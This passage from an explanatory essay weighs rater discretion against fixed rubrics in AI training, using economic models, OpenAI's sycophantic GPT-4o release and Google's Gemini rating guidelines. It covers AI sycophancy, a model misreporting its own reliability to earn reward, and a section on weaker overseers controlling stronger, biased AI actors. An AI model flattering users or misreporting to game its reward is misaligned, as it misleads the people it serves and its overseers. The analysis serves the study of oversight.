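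In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study with 15 practitioners at IBM. Each practitioner wrote criteria for an AI judge in six tasks, covering article summaries, the inclusiveness of an office party email, and whether a chatbot's answers were faithful to a company document. They did each kind of task twice, once scoring outputs individually against a rubric and once comparing outputs in pairs. After seeing the AI judge's verdicts, they could revise the criteria and run the judge again until they were satisfied.

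When participants used a rubric, their most common change was to make a definition more specific (37% of changes). One began with the criterion that the email should be inclusive and later specified words such as "holiday" and "festive". Others made a criterion more general or cut a three-level scale to yes or no. Participants also ran about 0.7 more evaluations per task with rubrics than when comparing pairs of outputs. A rubric seems to need more adjustment than a request to pick the better output, perhaps because the request specifies less.

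The number of evaluations suggests that drift was far from universal. Fifteen people did six tasks each, or 90 in total, and ran 131 evaluations. If they ran at least one evaluation per task, only 41 were repeats, so at least 49 tasks ended after one evaluation. Participants may have been satisfied quickly, or put in less effort than they would for their own products. Some changes may also have had little to do with discovering a standard. The second most common change, at 18%, was to switch to a different AI judge, and a person may reword a criterion because the judge has misunderstood it.

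Both studies support looking at outputs before settling on a rule, which is a weaker conclusion than leaving each score to the rater. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. A developer could do that with a trial batch and then apply a fixed rule to everything else. The case for continuing discretion after the trial depends on new kinds of output still appearing, which is likely when a model's outputs change during training.

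### Effort that nobody can measure

Suppose a developer has found all the criteria that matter but can measure only some of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) show in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that rewarding only what can be measured can leave an employer worse off than not tying pay to performance at all. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to teach what was on the test.

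Let t₁ be the agent's effort on a task the principal can measure and t₂ the effort on one it can't. The cost to the agent depends only on the total, C(t₁ + t₂). The principal observes t₁ with some random error and pays a basic wage w plus α for each measured unit. The agent therefore chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximise

w + αt₁ − C(t₁ + t₂)

An extra hour on the measured task gains the agent α − C′, where C′ is the cost of working an extra hour, and an extra hour on the unmeasured task gains −C′. The difference is always α, so if α is even slightly above zero, the agent puts all their effort into the measured task and t₂ falls to zero. This also holds for a risk-averse agent, who dislikes the random error but can't reduce it by dividing their effort differently.

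If α is zero, the agent has no reason to favour either task. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point, so an agent on a fixed wage still does some work and is willing to divide it between the tasks as the principal asks.

As a toy example, let C be ½(T − 10)², where T is total hours. On a fixed wage, the agent works 10 hours and will split them evenly if asked. If the principal pays 2 for each measured hour, the agent works until T − 10 = 2, which is 12 hours, all on the measured task. If the job is worthless without the other task, the principal gets two more hours of work but nothing of value. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in such a case the best contract of this form is a fixed wage, even if the agent doesn't mind risk.

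They use the result to explain why contracts for home remodelling rarely reward finishing on time, though delays are common and can be very disruptive. A homeowner can easily measure a delay but not courtesy or attention to detail. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality better, and their contracts often include incentives for finishing on time.

Tasks usually compete less completely than this. Suppose the agent does some of the unmeasured work willingly, and each extra hour of measured work displaces k hours of it. If the measurement is accurate, the best rate of pay is

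α = B₁ − kB₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of one more hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks. (In terms of the agent's costs, k is C₁₂/C₂₂. C₁₂ is how much an hour of measured work adds to the cost of another hour of unmeasured work, and C₂₂ is how much an hour of unmeasured work adds to it.) With B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 2, the best rate is 0.8 if k is 0.1, falls to 0.2 if k is 0.4, and reaches zero if k is 0.5. Inaccurate measurement lowers a positive rate further when the agent is risk-averse. If the two kinds of work help each other, k is negative and the best rate is above B₁.

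Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this lesson to AI. A developer can easily reward a self-driving car for speed but finds it hard to reward it for cooperating with other drivers. The developer may have to keep the speed reward low so that the less reliable cooperation reward has an effect. Similarly, a medical rubric that gives many points for doses and intervals might produce answers that list them correctly but do nothing to calm a frightened patient.

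How well the mathematics fits a language model depends on k. Models don't get tired, but a length limit restricts what an answer can include, and padding the answer to satisfy one criterion can make it worse on another. When an answer can easily meet both criteria, for example by giving the interval and warning about the interaction, k is close to zero and the developer loses little by rewarding only what it can measure.

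The result also supports weakening the incentive rather than using discretion. The counterpart of a fixed wage would be to leave the measured quality out of training. Rater discretion is better than that only if the rater can perceive the quality that the rule can't measure.

### Correcting a distorted measure

Companies often assume that supervisors can do this. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) starts with firms whose employees met the measures they were paid on in ways the firms didn't intend. Sears based its car mechanics' pay on the profits from repairs that customers authorised, and the mechanics persuaded customers to authorise repairs they didn't need. Heinz paid division managers a bonus only if earnings rose each year, so the managers shifted the timing of shipments and prepaid for services to make earnings grow steadily.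 The welding company Lincoln Electric also tied pay to a measure, by paying workers by the piece, but had much better results. In a typical year, about half of a worker's pay there came from a bonus based on management's view of their cooperation, innovation and dependability.

In Baker and colleagues' model, a worker's effort a is the probability that they contribute something of value to the firm. An objective measure gives a good result with probability μa. The worker knows μ before starting work, but the firm doesn't. μ averages 1, so the measure is right on average but wrong on particular days. A little effort can produce a good result when μ is high, while even excellent work rarely does when μ is near zero.

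The firm can pay a bonus β for a good result on the measure and a bonus b when the supervisor judges that the worker made a real contribution. With effort costing γa², the worker chooses

a = (b + μβ) / 2γ

The term μβ makes effort rise and fall with μ, for reasons unrelated to its value to the firm. If the firm uses only the measure, its best response is to keep the bonus small, at 1/(1 + v), where v is the variance of μ. A supervisor who sees the worker's real contribution can avoid the problem altogether. The best level for β is then (1 − b)/(1 + v), so the firm uses the measure only for the part of the incentive that the supervisor's bonus leaves unfilled. With v = 1, this gives:

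| Bonus for supervisor's judgement (b) | Bonus for the measure (β) | Share of the greatest possible surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 92% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

Surplus here means the value of the work minus the cost of the worker's effort. Giving judgement even a moderate role recovers most of the surplus lost to the distorted measure.

A firm may be unable to set b as high as it would like, because no court can check the supervisor's opinion and the firm can save money by claiming that good work was bad. The firm will pay only if keeping its workers' trust is worth more than the bonus. A very good objective measure can therefore make subjective bonuses impossible, since a firm that has lost its workers' trust can fall back on the measure. But when the measure is too poor to support a profitable contract by itself, improving it makes the firm's relationship with its workers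 more valuable, so the firm can credibly promise a larger subjective bonus.

This difficulty, which Baker and colleagues analyse most closely, hardly arises when ratings train a model, because the training algorithm applies each score as it stands and there is no bonus to withhold. The problem could return, though, in a contractor's pay. It is still doubtful whether the rater can see an output's real quality. Baker and colleagues first assume that supervisors judge perfectly, then show that the main results hold when supervisors make mistakes. They leave biased supervisors for further work.

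They also consider a supervisor who can see afterwards how far the measure was distorted on a particular day and adjust how much it counts. A rater could do the same with a rubric total, marking down an output whose points came from padding.

### What OpenAI's testers noticed

OpenAI released a flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 despite some testers' unease, and later explained how it came to do so. Before a release, the company runs automated tests and an A/B test that compares a small number of users' reactions to the new model with reactions to the existing one. Experienced model designers also spend time talking to the new model. The company informally calls these sessions "vibe checks" and says they involve judgement and taste.

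The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. The automated test results were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published specification for its models explicitly discourages it and staff had discussed the risk for some time.

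The testers' impressions were therefore the only reason to hold the update back, and OpenAI later said it was wrong to release it. The programmer Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the vibe checks.

OpenAI then changed its rule for releases. Previously, the tests that could block a launch had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while tests for hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) and deception had served more to track progress. Under the new rule, hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems can block a launch. OpenAI has committed in advance to acting on indirect measurements or qualitative impressions of these problems even when the A/B results look good, so that it doesn't set aside its testers' judgement.

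The episode shows that people can notice a fault that no existing test measures, as Baker and colleagues assume supervisors can. It doesn't show how reliable such impressions are, because testers who complained about every update would also have been right about this one. OpenAI had already released several major updates to GPT-4o, but it doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine.

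Sycophancy was also foreseeable, unlike the faults that make rules incomplete. The company had written it down as something to avoid but had not built a test for it. A fixed test might have given a clearer warning than the testers' feeling that something was off. The testers were judging a whole model shortly before release, which is a different job from scoring thousands of single outputs during training.

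### Uncertain weights

The remaining argument for discretion holds even if raters see no more than a rule could measure. If a teacher announces which chapters will be on the exam, pupils study only those. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) analyses an agent with two tasks who alone knows which is easier. Under a transparent incentive scheme, the agent concentrates on the easy task. An opaque scheme leaves the agent unsure which task will earn more, so a risk-averse agent spreads effort across both, but it also makes the agent bear more risk. Ederer and colleagues identify conditions under which opaque schemes still do better than transparent ones, and even eliminate all the loss caused by the agent's private knowledge.

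A toy example shows why risk aversion matters. An agent has 10 hours to divide between tasks A and B, and each hour spent on A instead of B saves them 0.2 in effort. The principal wants both done. If each task openly pays 0.5 an hour, the agent spends all 10 hours on A. Now suppose that a coin toss after the work is done decides which task pays 1 an hour, and the other pays nothing. With h hours on A, the agent earns h or 10 − h with equal probability. The average is 5 whatever the agent does, and the variance is (h − 5)². If the agent's dislike of risk reduces their welfare by 0.1 times the variance, they maximise

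5 + 0.2h − 0.1(h − 5)²

and choose h = 6. Uncertainty has changed the split from 10–0 to 6–4. An agent who didn't mind risk would still spend all 10 hours on A, because the average pay for each task is the same as before.

The argument is harder to apply to models in training, because reinforcement learning of the kind used for InstructGPT raises average reward and so behaves like an agent who doesn't mind risk. If half the raters care only about A and half only about B, the reward model will tend to learn something like their average, and the language model can concentrate on whichever is easier. The uncertainty also disappears over time, because training tries very many outputs and keeps what scored well. The argument fits human contractors better, since they may be risk-averse and may not know which parts of their work someone will check.

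A developer could also keep the scoring opaque without giving raters discretion, by drawing the weights at random before seeing any outputs, keeping them secret and applying them exactly. The rule would still be fully fixed in advance, and raters' varying tastes would only add noise.

### Favouritism and flattery

An old objection to subjective evaluation is that a supervisor who decides bonuses by judgement can favour friends or discriminate by sex or nationality. Employees who know this may spend their time pleasing the boss and report what the boss already believes instead of what they found. If ratings work the same way, a developer that leaves scores to its raters will train a model to agree with them.

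Supporters of discretion have good answers to concerns about favouritism. A developer can stop raters from favouring a model they like by hiding which model wrote each output. It can also limit how many high scores raters give. Some firms do this with supervisors, requiring them to spread their ratings across a fixed range so that they can't give every employee top marks. In a model by Zábojník (2010), committing to such a forced distribution is valuable only if the firm has many workers or its verifiable measure of performance is poor. Human feedback seems to roughly meet both conditions, since developers need many outputs rated and use human raters mainly where they have no better way to check the answer. A choice between two outputs already works as a forced distribution, because one has to win and the other lose.

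Hiding the author from raters doesn't help against flattery, because the flattery is in the output itself. Making raters choose between answers doesn't help either if they choose the more flattering one. Developers can use more raters, but this averages out only the tastes that raters don't share. Suppose flattery adds half a point to a typical rater's score, and individual raters vary around this with a standard deviation of one point. Averaging the scores of 100 independent raters reduces the standard deviation to 0.1 points but leaves the half point unchanged. The thumbs-up data behind the GPT-4o update came from a very large number of people, but that would not have removed any taste for flattery they shared.

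Defenders of rater discretion can also reply that fixed rules move favouritism to the stage when the rules are written. The IBM participants who wrote criteria for an inclusive email had very different ideas of what to reward. Some wanted it to name Christmas, Hanukkah, Kwanzaa and Diwali, while others wanted no mention of any culture. One set a $40 limit on gifts. Any of these rules, applied consistently, would impose its author's preference on every output. A written preference is still easier to find and challenge than a rater's unwritten one.

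Rules can be biased too, but that doesn't make raters any harder to flatter. The more promising defence is to choose raters who recognise flattery and to tell them to mark it down, which takes away some of their discretion. In response, OpenAI both gave its testers' impressions more weight in release decisions and began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process.

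## The case for limited discretion and partial commitment

Telling raters to mark down flattery is a simple case of limited discretion. Economists have studied compromises like this since the 1970s, when Bengt Holmstrom began studying how much freedom an owner should give a manager who knows more about the business but has slightly different goals. Often the best answer is to let the manager choose within a limited range. Another compromise is to follow a fixed rule most of the time and leave a few decisions to judgement.

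### Choosing within bounds

In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) study a principal who commits to a set of decisions and lets a better-informed but biased agent pick from it. The principal can't pay the agent more for one decision than for another. They show that the best set is an unbroken range if the principal's and agent's preferences are similar enough.

The standard textbook case works as a toy example of rating. An output deserves a score θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The rater sees θ but prefers to give a score that is higher by b = 0.2. The developer wants to minimize the average squared difference between the given score and θ.

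A rater with complete freedom gives θ + 0.2 to an output that deserves θ, so the squared error is always 0.2², or 0.040. Under a cap of 0.8, the rater still adds 0.2 to the scores of outputs that deserve less than 0.6, which contributes 0.6 × 0.040 = 0.024 to the average squared error. All better outputs get 0.8. Those scores range from 0.2 too high to 0.2 too low and contribute only 0.005, for a total of 0.029.

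| Rating protocol | Score given | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Any score allowed | θ + 0.2 | 0.040 |
| Any score up to 0.8 allowed | θ + 0.2, or 0.8 if that is lower | 0.029 |
| Same score for every output | 0.5 | 0.083 |

The best cap is 0.8 because the outputs scored at the cap deserve 0.8 on average. To set a cap in practice, a developer could choose a possible cap, have specialists rescore the outputs that unrestricted raters scored at or above it, and lower it if the specialists' average was below it.

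The best range narrows as the bias grows. With a bias of 0.05, the best cap is 0.95 and removes only 7% of the error. With a bias of 0.5 or more, the rater's knowledge no longer helps, and the developer should give every output the same score.

If a developer does not know which way each rater leans, it can, in this example, allow scores from 0.2 to 0.8. Generous raters never want to score below 0.2 and harsh raters never want to score above 0.8, so each limit affects only the raters whose bias it corrects. The error is 0.029 for both kinds of rater.

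The limits prevent unbiased raters, who would otherwise make no errors, from giving very high or very low scores, so their error rises to 0.005. The benefit is also smaller than the table suggests, because an ordinary scale already stops at 1, which cuts the generous rater's error from 0.040 to 0.035. On such a scale, limits of 0.2 and 0.8 help only if more than half the raters are biased.

The standard case also applies much better to scores than to comparisons. A rater who adds 0.2 to both outputs still picks the right winner. If the developer derived comparisons from capped scores, the cap would create a tie whenever both outputs deserved more than 0.6, which happens in 16% of pairs. Biases distort comparisons only when they favour one output over the other, as a preference for long answers does. For that bias, the equivalent of a cap would be an instruction not to pick a winner on length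 alone.

### Where the limits should go

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2005) applies the same reasoning to a person planning their own savings. The person knows they will later be tempted to overspend, but may also have a good reason to spend, such as an illness, that no outsider can verify. Their plan can't depend on that reason, so they can only remove some of their future choices.

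In the model, θ is how much the person needs money now. Beforehand, they value spending c and saving k at θU(c) + W(k). When the time comes, they act on θU(c) + βW(k), where β is below 1 and measures temptation. A tempted person with need θ therefore behaves like an untempted person with need θ/β. If β is 0.8 and the greatest possible need is 1.5, anyone whose need is above 1.2 will try to spend more than even the greatest need would justify, so letting them choose freely would only let them overspend.

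Amador and colleagues conclude that the best plan always treats everyone above some level of need alike, as a minimum savings requirement does. They also give an exact condition for when such a minimum is the best plan on its own. When temptation is mild, nearly every distribution of needs meets that condition.

By the same argument, a developer should usually limit raters at the end of the scale they tend to favour. If outputs almost never deserve full marks, a rater's frequent full marks probably reflect their taste more than the quality of the outputs.

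When the condition fails, the plan may need a gap in the permitted range or what economists call money burning, where a choice carries a cost but nobody receives the money. In *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, Ambrus and Egorov correct two of the original results by showing that the best plan can include money burning in cases where Amador and colleagues had ruled it out. It can even apply to the people with the greatest need.

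A rating protocol could use money burning by requiring raters to fill in a ten-minute form before they can give full marks. The time itself is wasted, but raters who only vaguely like an output will tend not to fill in the form.

Limits can also encourage raters to read more carefully. Ball and Gao (2024) find that when an agent must make an effort to become informed, a gap in the permitted choices can motivate that effort, while a cap restrains bias. Suppose an unbiased rater who skips the reading gives every output 0.5. If the developer forbids scores between 0.3 and 0.7, that rater has to choose one of those two numbers, and their error rises from 0.083 to 0.123. The gap raises a careful reader's error by only 0.005. Reading therefore reduces error by 0.118 with the gap, compared with 0.083 without it. This works only on raters who care about accuracy, because someone who doesn't can pick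 0.7 every time.

### An overseer with its own bias

In practice, the developer usually relies on a team leader or another AI system to set limits for each rater or model, and that overseer may be biased too. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) analyse this case in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, which is part of the work UK AISI funds. A human wants an action a to match θ, which is again uniform between 0 and 1. A capable actor sees θ but prefers θ + b. A weaker overseer can't see θ but knows b, perhaps from reading the actor's chain of thought, and prefers θ + w.

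The human chooses how much power to give the overseer:

- **Approval.** The overseer either lets the actor do as it likes or rejects it, in which case the action is 0.5.
- **Restriction.** The overseer chooses which actions to permit.
- **Reward-setting.** The overseer chooses how much reward the actor gets for each action.

In rating work, the actor might be a rater, and the overseer might be a team leader who knows how generous each rater is but hasn't studied the outputs. The leader could accept or discard a rater's scores, set a range for each rater, or change what the rater gains by giving a higher score. Bergemann and colleagues have in mind AI systems in which a weaker but more trusted model supervises a stronger one.

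The overseer always gains from more power, but the human may not. An overseer who sets rewards can penalize the actor by 2(b − w) per unit of a. This lowers the actor's choice by b − w, to θ + w, which is the overseer's favourite action. The human's loss is then w², whatever the actor's bias b.

Suppose w is 0.1, and the actor has a bias of 0.3 with probability p and otherwise none. An overseer with only the power to approve will approve both the biased and the unbiased actor, because even the biased one is better for the overseer than an action fixed at 0.5. The human loses nothing with an unbiased actor and 0.09 with a biased one, or 0.09p on average.

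When the overseer can restrict actions, it caps the biased actor at 0.9, which reduces the human's loss from 0.09 to 0.063. But because the overseer prefers slightly higher actions, it also forbids the unbiased actor from going below 0.2, which raises the human's loss from zero to 0.0027. The average loss is 0.0027 + 0.0607p, compared with 0.01 under reward-setting, whatever the value of p.

| Chance that the actor is biased | Loss with approval | Loss with restriction | Loss with reward-setting |
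|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0045 | 0.0057 | 0.0100 |
| 10% | 0.0090 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 |
| 20% | 0.0180 | 0.0148 | 0.0100 |

Approval is best if p is below about 0.091, restriction from there to about 0.121, and reward-setting above that. A more powerful overseer replaces more of the actor's bias with its own, which helps when the actor is probably the more biased of the two but hurts when the overseer would mostly be overriding unbiased actors.

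More bias in the overseer has the opposite effect. If p stays at 5%, reward-setting is best only while w is below about 0.06, restriction is best from there to about 0.08, and approval is best beyond that. A developer choosing between these arrangements would therefore need to estimate the bias of its reviewers as well as its raters or models. Because the thresholds are so close together, a rough estimate might not show which arrangement is best.

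In another example, Bergemann and colleagues ask whether the designer should test agents before deciding how much freedom to give them. They assume that an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one. If abler agents are also less biased, the test works, because those who pass get more freedom and have no reason to hide their skill. If abler agents are more biased, the designer would want to restrict those who pass, so able agents would fail on purpose. The designer then does best by setting the same limits for everyone. Developers who give experienced raters more latitude are assuming that more skilled raters are also less biased.

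### Rewards that keep the overseer honest

The human can also let the overseer choose from a set of reward schedules that the human fixes in advance. In the scheme that Bergemann and colleagues propose, choosing a schedule amounts to making a claim about the actor's bias. If the overseer claims that the bias is b̂, the schedule lowers the actor's reward by 2b̂ per unit of action between 0 and 1. If the claim is true, this cancels the bias, and the actor chooses θ, the action the human wants.

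An overseer with w = 0.1 has a reason to lie. If the actor's bias is 0.3, the overseer can claim it is 0.2, which leaves the actor with a bias of 0.1, exactly what the overseer wants.

To prevent this, every schedule also permits two extreme actions that nobody wants, such as 1.8 and −0.8. Their rewards are set so that the actor chooses 1.8 only when θ plus its leftover bias is more than 1. That never happens after a true claim, but after a claim that is 0.1 too low it happens whenever θ is above 0.9. The lie brings the actor closer to the overseer's favourite action in 90% of cases, which is worth 0.009 to the overseer on average. In the other 10% the actor goes to 1.8, which costs the overseer 0.055. (The extreme action at −0.8 deters claims that are too high in the same way.)

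The human doesn't need to know the overseer's bias, only an upper limit on its size, w̄. The upper extreme action has to be greater than

1 + w̄ + √(w̄² + 2w̄)

which is about 1.56 if w̄ is 0.1. The overseer then does best by telling the truth, and the human's loss is zero.

This result depends on strong assumptions. The overseer has to know the actor's bias exactly, and that bias has to be the same for every θ. The actor has to see θ perfectly and respond precisely to its rewards, and giving those rewards must not make the human worse off. The extreme actions also have to be real options, so the human must be prepared for the actor to take one.

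Mistakes cause large losses for the same reason that lies do. Suppose an honest overseer misjudges the actor's bias by 0.05 in either direction. The actor then takes an extreme action 5% of the time, and the human's loss rises from zero to 0.036. If an overseer with w = 0.1 made equally large mistakes while setting rewards freely, the average loss would be 0.0125. Unless the developer can measure its raters' or models' biases very accurately, it may do better to tolerate a small bias in the overseer. Bergemann and colleagues call their paper preliminary and describe its examples as deliberately stylised.

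### Keeping to the rule only most of the time

Partial commitment limits how often a judge has discretion rather than which scores they can give. In *Adversarial Elicitation*, Iakovlev (2026) studies a principal who announces a plan, follows it with probability χ, and otherwise does whatever seems best after hearing a report from a better-informed agent. The main application is an algorithm that decides most cases while a human decides the rest. In AI training, the agent could be a model that reports whether its answer is reliable. A fixed automated rule would score most answers, and a person would judge a few.

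The agent's reports are cheap talk, meaning that sending them doesn't directly reduce the agent's payoff and the principal can't check them. The agent also wants the highest possible score whatever the truth is.

These assumptions make a fully binding rule fragile. If one report earned the agent more than the others, the agent would always send it. To learn anything, the principal has to make every report equally attractive, but then the agent has no reason to tell the truth.

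In one of Iakovlev's examples, an auditor wants to give a high score only to a bank with high standards. The bank dislikes risk and values a score of a at √a. There is a 40% chance that its standards are high. Under the best fully binding plan, the bank has a one-in-three chance of a score of 1, and otherwise gets 0, if it reports high standards. If it reports low standards, it gets 1/9 for certain. Both options are worth 1/3 to the bank. If the bank reports honestly, the auditor's average payoff is 0.67, compared with 0.60 if the auditor ignored the reports. But the bank would do just as well by reporting at random, and the auditor would still have to follow the plan.

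Iakovlev judges each arrangement by its worst equilibrium, where an equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which neither side gains by changing what it does. Neither a fully binding rule nor complete discretion guarantees the principal more than it could get without any reports. With complete discretion, this is because the principal ignores meaningless reports, and an agent whose reports are ignored has no reason to make them meaningful.

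Occasional discretion can break this pattern. Suppose quality is either low or high, and the agent reports one or the other. Half the time, the principal follows a plan that awards 0 for "low" and 1 for "high". The other half, the principal awards the score that best fits what the report reveals, which is 0 if quality is certainly low and 1 if it is certainly high. Call these discretionary scores s(low) and s(high). An agent who uses both reports must expect to earn the same from each:

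½ × 0 + ½ × s(low) = ½ × 1 + ½ × s(high)

So s(low) must exceed s(high) by 1. That is possible only if s(low) is 1 and s(high) is 0, meaning the principal takes "low" as proof of high quality. The agent then says "low" when quality is high and "high" when quality is low, which Iakovlev calls the Socrates Effect. The reports still reveal everything, because the principal can reverse them.

The plan does badly here, because it gives 0 to every high-quality agent and 1 to every low-quality one. The principal can reduce this problem by exercising discretion less often. In this example, the plan's two scores have to differ by (1 − χ)/χ, where χ is the probability that the plan applies. The gap is 1 when the plan applies half the time, 0.11 when it applies 90% of the time, and 0.01 at 99%. A small chance of human judgement is therefore enough to keep the reports informative, and the fixed rule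 can use the information in almost every case. The guarantee holds only if that chance stays above zero.

With more than two levels of quality, the principal can guarantee less. Iakovlev shows that the best guarantee then comes from a single yes-or-no question, because extra options give the agent more ways to manipulate the outcome. In his example of a health insurer with three types of applicant, the insurer's payoff is about 0.21 with no reports, 0.23 with the best guarantee, and 0.27 under a fully binding plan if applicants cooperate.

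There are good reasons to doubt this would work for ratings. Iakovlev assumes that the agent doesn't always send the same report, and he acknowledges that partial commitment can't stop an agent from doing so. In the example above, suppose every agent says "high" and the principal would assume the worst of anyone who said "low". Saying "high" then earns at least 0.5 and saying "low" earns nothing, so no agent has a reason to switch. A model in training could easily settle into this pattern, since reinforcement learning favours whichever report has earned more so far.

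The balance is also easy to upset. If the plan in the example applied 60% of the time instead of 50%, with the same scores, agents would always say "high". A developer would have to know fairly precisely what the model gains from each score, and human judges would have to work out what the reports had come to mean. When a developer can check reports, as OpenAI does with confessions, it is simpler to reward accurate ones directly.

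### Limits that raters can use

A developer can apply delegation theory more directly by letting raters adjust a rubric total by a limited amount. Suppose, in another toy example, that a ten-point rubric misses qualities worth anything from −3 to +3 points, all equally likely. The rater sees what the rubric missed but is 2 points too generous. The average squared error is 3.0 if the developer uses the rubric alone and 4.0 if the rater can adjust the total without limit. If the rater can move the total by at most 1 point in either direction, the error falls to 2.2, so even a rater who is less accurate than the rubric can improve its scores.

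With this limit, the better answer would still have lost in the case of the missing interval. Answer A, with the drug warning, scored 7 and answer B scored 10. A rater who could move each total by 1 point could only bring them to 8 and 9, so B would still win. To reverse the result, the rater would have to move each total by more than 1.5 points. The best limit for ordinary errors can therefore be too tight for rare cases where the rubric omits something serious.

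For such cases, the developer could allow larger changes if the rater writes down a reason. Like money burning, this means an override takes some effort, but here the effort also produces information. A note saying "warns about an interaction with the patient's other medicine" shows the developer which criterion to consider before the next round of training. The reason has to be something another person can check, such as a named error. Otherwise raters can justify any preference by calling the answer "clearer overall".

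Another option is to control when raters form an overall view. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, proposed the Mediating Assessments Protocol for important business decisions. The decision-makers agree on a list of separate assessments, make each one independently, and discuss their overall judgement only after completing them all. A rater might similarly score an answer's accuracy, completeness and tone before giving an overall score, which would not have to match the total. A rater who knew about the drug interaction could still prefer answer A, but would first have to record that it lacked the interval. Because the protocol only governs the steps before the overall judgement, it doesn't stop a rater from completing the separate assessments and then following their bias in the overall score.

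### The right to skip

Raters can also have discretion over whether to judge an output. In December 2024, Google reduced this freedom for some contractors who evaluated its Gemini models through the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which drew on TechCrunch's reporting. The earlier guidelines told raters to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, such as in coding or mathematics. The new version read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to judge the parts they understood and note that they didn't know the subject. They could still skip if much of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and required a special consent form.

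One contractor objected that skipping had let someone better qualified do the task. Google told Engadget that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. It said their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but help measure, in aggregate, how well its systems work.

A toy example shows what might happen if a model were trained on such ratings. Suppose 73% of competent raters prefer A, which implies a reward gap of about 1 under the Bradley–Terry formula. If a tenth of the raters don't understand the subject and guess, A's share falls to 71% and the gap to 0.89. If those raters all choose B instead because it sounds more confident, A's share falls to 66% and the gap to 0.65. As with flattery, errors that raters share do more damage than scattered ones.

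Google's change might do little harm if the notes led someone to separate judgements of style from judgements of fact. A single overall score can't show which a rater was judging. But if raters can skip any prompt, they may avoid those that are merely long or tedious, and the developer may end up with few ratings on the subjects where its model most needs them. A reasonable limit would be to let raters skip only for lack of expertise, and to send the skipped prompts to a specialist.

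### What happens when managers overrule a test

Adjustments and overrides help only if people use them when they know something that isn't reflected in the score. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, tested this with data from 15 firms that hired people for routine service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. The firms had introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers saw the result and were encouraged to use it, but could still hire whomever they preferred.

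The test itself was useful. Different sites adopted it at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare about 266,000 hires made with and without it, controlling for differences between sites and hiring dates. People hired with the test stayed in the job just over 25% longer. This mattered to the firms because half of those who left had gone within 99 days, and the first weeks of the job were paid training.

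The researchers then measured how often each of 445 managers overruled the test, for example by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available. They counted every pair in which a manager hired a lower-rated applicant over an available higher-rated one, then divided by the largest possible number of such pairs. If 10 green and 5 yellow applicants compete for three jobs and the manager hires two greens and one yellow, the yellow was hired over 8 greens, which makes 8 pairs. Hiring three yellows would have produced the maximum of 30 pairs, so the exception rate is 8/30, or 27%. The average rate in the data was 22%.

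Managers who overruled the test more often made worse hires, which suggests they sometimes overruled it when they did not know better. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the people they hired stayed 6–7% less time. The test's benefit was also smaller where exceptions were common. It was about 26% at a site with an average exception rate and about 9% at a site one standard deviation above that.

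These managers weren't randomly assigned, and some may have had weaker green applicants to choose from. Hoffman and colleagues therefore compared people hired as exceptions with higher-rated applicants from the same pool whom the manager passed over and hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellow did, though this estimate was imprecise. When the exception was a red applicant, passed-over greens stayed 14% longer and passed-over yellows 12% longer. The data also didn't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would seem to have overruled the test. But the main result also held in applicant pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where refusals were less likely to explain an exception.

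Workers hired by managers with high exception rates were not measurably more productive in the data on output per hour, which was available for about a quarter of hires. So there was no sign that these managers had accepted shorter stays in exchange for more productive workers.

This is good evidence against unlimited overrides, but it doesn't show that managers should never overrule the test. The study compares managers who made more exceptions with managers who made fewer, and those who made fewer may have been right about the ones they made. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms might limit the number of exceptions, and cite later theoretical work by Frankel on when such a limit is best. They warn that stricter limits could demoralise managers and would waste the knowledge of those who judge well.

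Overrides could be more or less valuable in rating than in hiring. The firms' test was based on data about which answers predicted success in the job, whereas a rubric may be only its author's best guess, so raters may have more to correct. The jobs were also simple, and the managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired. Hoffman and colleagues expect private judgement to be worth more in skilled and complex work, which describes much of what experts now rate. But the managers had a reason to care how their hires turned out, while a rater usually never learns whether an override was right.

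A developer could run a similar test on its own raters. It would record the rubric total before each adjustment, then have specialists judge a random sample of the outputs without seeing either score. If the adjustments brought scores closer to the specialists' judgments on some subjects, the developer could allow larger adjustments on those subjects.

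## Whether fixed criteria make ratings more accurate

A fixed scoring rule can make raters more consistent without making them more accurate. Raters are consistent when they give the same output the same score, which psychologists call reliability. Their scores are accurate, or valid, when they track the output's quality. A developer needs only a second rater to measure reliability, but measuring validity requires finding out how good the output is.

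In a toy example, two raters compare pairs of medical answers, and one answer in each pair is better. When they judge freely, each rater picks the better answer 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 68% of pairs, with both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. The developer then tells them to prefer whichever answer cites more sources. Both raters count the sources correctly, so agreement rises to 100%. But if the answer with more sources is better in only 60% of pairs, accuracy falls from 80% to 60%.

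| | Free judgement | Counting sources |
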